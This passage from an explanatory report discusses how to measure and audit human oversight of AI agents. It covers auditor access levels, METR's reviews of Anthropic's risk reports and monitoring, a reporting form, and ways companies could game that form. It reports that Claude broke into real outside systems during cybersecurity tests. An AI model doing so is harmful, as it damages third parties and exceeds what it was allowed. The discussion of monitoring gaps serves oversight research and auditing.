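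A list of what an AI agent may do without human approval is nearly a written record of how much its developer trusts it. A laboratory that lets an agent start a large training run without approval has decided that it can tolerate the agent's mistakes. The list may not match practice, though, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

Retrospectives would provide the best evidence about e, the share of failures that people prevent, but they are the hardest to do. The laboratory picks AI outputs at random, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. For each one, it records whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects anyone found, when they found them and how serious they were. People tend to review the riskiest work, so reviewed code may have more defects than unreviewed code even if the reviewers are excellent.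 A laboratory could avoid this bias by choosing at random which of its ordinary changes people review.

Chan and colleagues warn that most of these measures are lagging indicators, and that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside groups check the figures and that governments collect the most sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Even with accurate figures, someone would still have to decide when to act on them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a threshold at which its published measures would trigger limits.

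### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor's access determines which of these figures they can verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, an organization chart, written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
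| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, sampled logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, and all relevant staff | Sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Very little, by design |

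Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

Checking claims about human review requires at least AAL-2. An auditor at AAL-1 could read a policy that requires engineers to approve risky code, but would have to take the company's word that they do. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the policy with a sample of logs and interview the engineers. That level of access would probably have revealed Presto's off-site agents, who were part of the company's ordinary operations. Nate's founder allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate, so an auditor might have needed AAL-3 to see it.

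### What private evidence changed at Anthropic

METR has had differing amounts of access when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the company's August report, so in that respect it fell short even of AAL-1. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

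The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards were good. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version did not change this overall verdict, but led them to think that the fallback, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

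Anthropic chooses to have people read only 50 flagged transcripts a week. A reviewer who knows of cases where the company's monitoring software performed badly should be less willing to interpret that choice as well-founded trust in the software. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of code changes among the measures that can block harmful actions, so how well those reviews work matters to the company's safety argument as well as its engineering.

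METR disagreed more with Anthropic when it had more access. In May, METR (2026), which had seen some private material, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic later shared the private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July.

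Preparing for an audit can also reveal incidents that automated searches miss. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth in a set that the automated search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

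AI laboratories compete at least as fiercely as robotaxi companies, yet Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the same outside organization access for the pilot assessment that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Waymo and Tesla could presumably give a regulator their intervention rates on similar terms.

### A short reporting form

The form below takes the permissions, hours and defects from Chan and colleagues, the interventions from Markey's question, and the overload rule from Zoox. It uses hours instead of headcount because a reviewer may spend most of the day on other work. The answers cover one quarter at an invented company that uses an AI agent to change its payment software.

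| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Work done | 40,000 code changes, of which 10,000 are high-risk |
| 2. Permissions | A person must approve high-risk changes; the agent releases the rest alone |
| 3. Who requires the human | Customers' contracts for 2,000 of the high-risk changes, the company for 8,000 |
| 4. Human checks | All 10,000 high-risk changes and a random 1,500 of the others |
| 5. Interventions | 630 changes corrected or rejected, 22 of them for serious defects, all high-risk |
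| 6. Human time | 2,300 hours, including contractors |
| 7. Overload | The agent pauses when 500 changes are waiting; it paused for six hours |
| 8. Planted errors | Reviewers caught 55 of 100 hidden in high-risk changes |
| 9. Serious defects found after release | 18 in high-risk changes, 6 in the others |

An auditor can use these answers to estimate what review costs and how many defects it catches. The reviewers spent an average of 12 minutes on each check, which costs $20 at $100 an hour. They caught 22 of the 40 known serious defects in high-risk changes, or 55%, which matches the rate in the test with planted errors. Before review, about one high-risk change in 250 had a serious defect. The known rate among low-risk changes is one in 5,000, but nobody read 95% of them, so some defects may still be hidden.

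The break-even rule then gives an estimate of what the company believes. Suppose a serious defect costs it $50,000. A review pays for itself if more than about one change in 1,400 has such a defect. High-risk changes are well above that rate and low-risk changes seem to be below it, so the company's staffing fits the record. If a serious defect costs $1 million, the break-even rate is one in 27,500. Leaving low-risk changes unread would then make sense only if the company thought the agent more than five times as reliable as the record suggests. An auditor should ask whether the company's managers overrate the agent, are short of reviewers or expect someone else to bear the loss.

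The 2,000 reviews that customers demanded don't belong in this calculation, which is why the form has a third item.

### How companies could game the form

| Item | How to game it | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work done | Split changes into smaller ones to lower the defect rate | Defects per finished project |
| 2. Permissions | Require approval on paper and grant exceptions freely | Release logs matched with approvals |
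| 3. Who requires the human | Ask a customer to demand a reviewer the company wants anyway | Drafts and letters from the contract negotiations |
| 4. Human checks | Approve changes without reading them | Minutes per check, planted errors |
| 5. Interventions | Count only some people's corrections, as Presto did | Full edit history |
| 6. Human time | Leave out contractors, or count idle hours as review | Invoices, time-tracking records |
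| 7. Overload | Report quarterly averages that hide a bad day | The longest queue, with times |
| 8. Planted errors | Use easy errors, or warn the reviewers | Errors chosen by the auditor; the catch rate for real defects |
| 9. Defects after release | Call serious defects minor, or stop looking for them | Outage records, customer complaints |

A company could also cut human review to look confident. Suppose the invented company stops reviewing half of its high-risk changes, although the agent has not improved. Interventions fall from 630 to about 330, and human time falls from 2,300 hours to 1,300. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that the agent had become nearly twice as reliable.

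Items 8 and 9 together expose the bluff. If N is the number of changes and D the number of serious defects that people find after release, then the defect rate before review is

p = D/(N × (1 − e))

where planted errors provide the estimate of e. Originally this was 18/(10,000 × 0.45), or one in 250. After the cut, reviewers catch only about 27.5% of planted errors, because they never open half of the changes, and about 29 real defects escape. The formula gives 29/(10,000 × 0.725), which is still one in 250. If the agent had really become twice as good, only about 15 defects would have escaped and the answer would have been close to one in 500.

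The calculation works only if the auditor plants errors in all high-risk changes, including those no one is assigned to review, and removes any that remain before release. If the auditor planted them only in changes that people still review, the catch rate would stay at 55% and would not reveal the cut. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, and real defects must eventually surface. A rise from 18 escaped defects to 29 in a single quarter could be chance, but four such quarters in a row would be hard to explain by chance.

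Companies may want to look more automated to one audience and less to another. Presto overstated its automation to investors, and Chan and colleagues worry about laboratories understating theirs to governments. A regulator can compare what a company tells investors with what it tells governments.

Robotaxi companies can also lower their request rate by programming their cars to proceed when uncertain instead of requesting help, which may make the streets more dangerous. When Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, he acknowledged that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. A maximum request rate would penalize companies for using that backup. Regulators would do better to collect the rate alongside crashes, traffic violations and blocked roads, and to investigate when the rate falls while the others rise.

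### Where the law requires a human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that the law is vague about how well they must understand it.

A human overseer required by law reveals no more about a company's confidence in its AI system than the safety drivers that California required. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In those cases, only a third checker would suggest that the company had doubts of its own.

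A rule requiring human oversight still leaves companies many other choices, and these can be informative. If the law requires one overseer, for example, the company may choose to give her only 30 seconds per application. It may do so because it trusts the software or because it regards the overseer as a formality. An auditor could at least plant errors to measure how many she catches. A company's behavior after a requirement ends is also informative. Nuro kept its safety drivers for six months after California allowed it to remove them.
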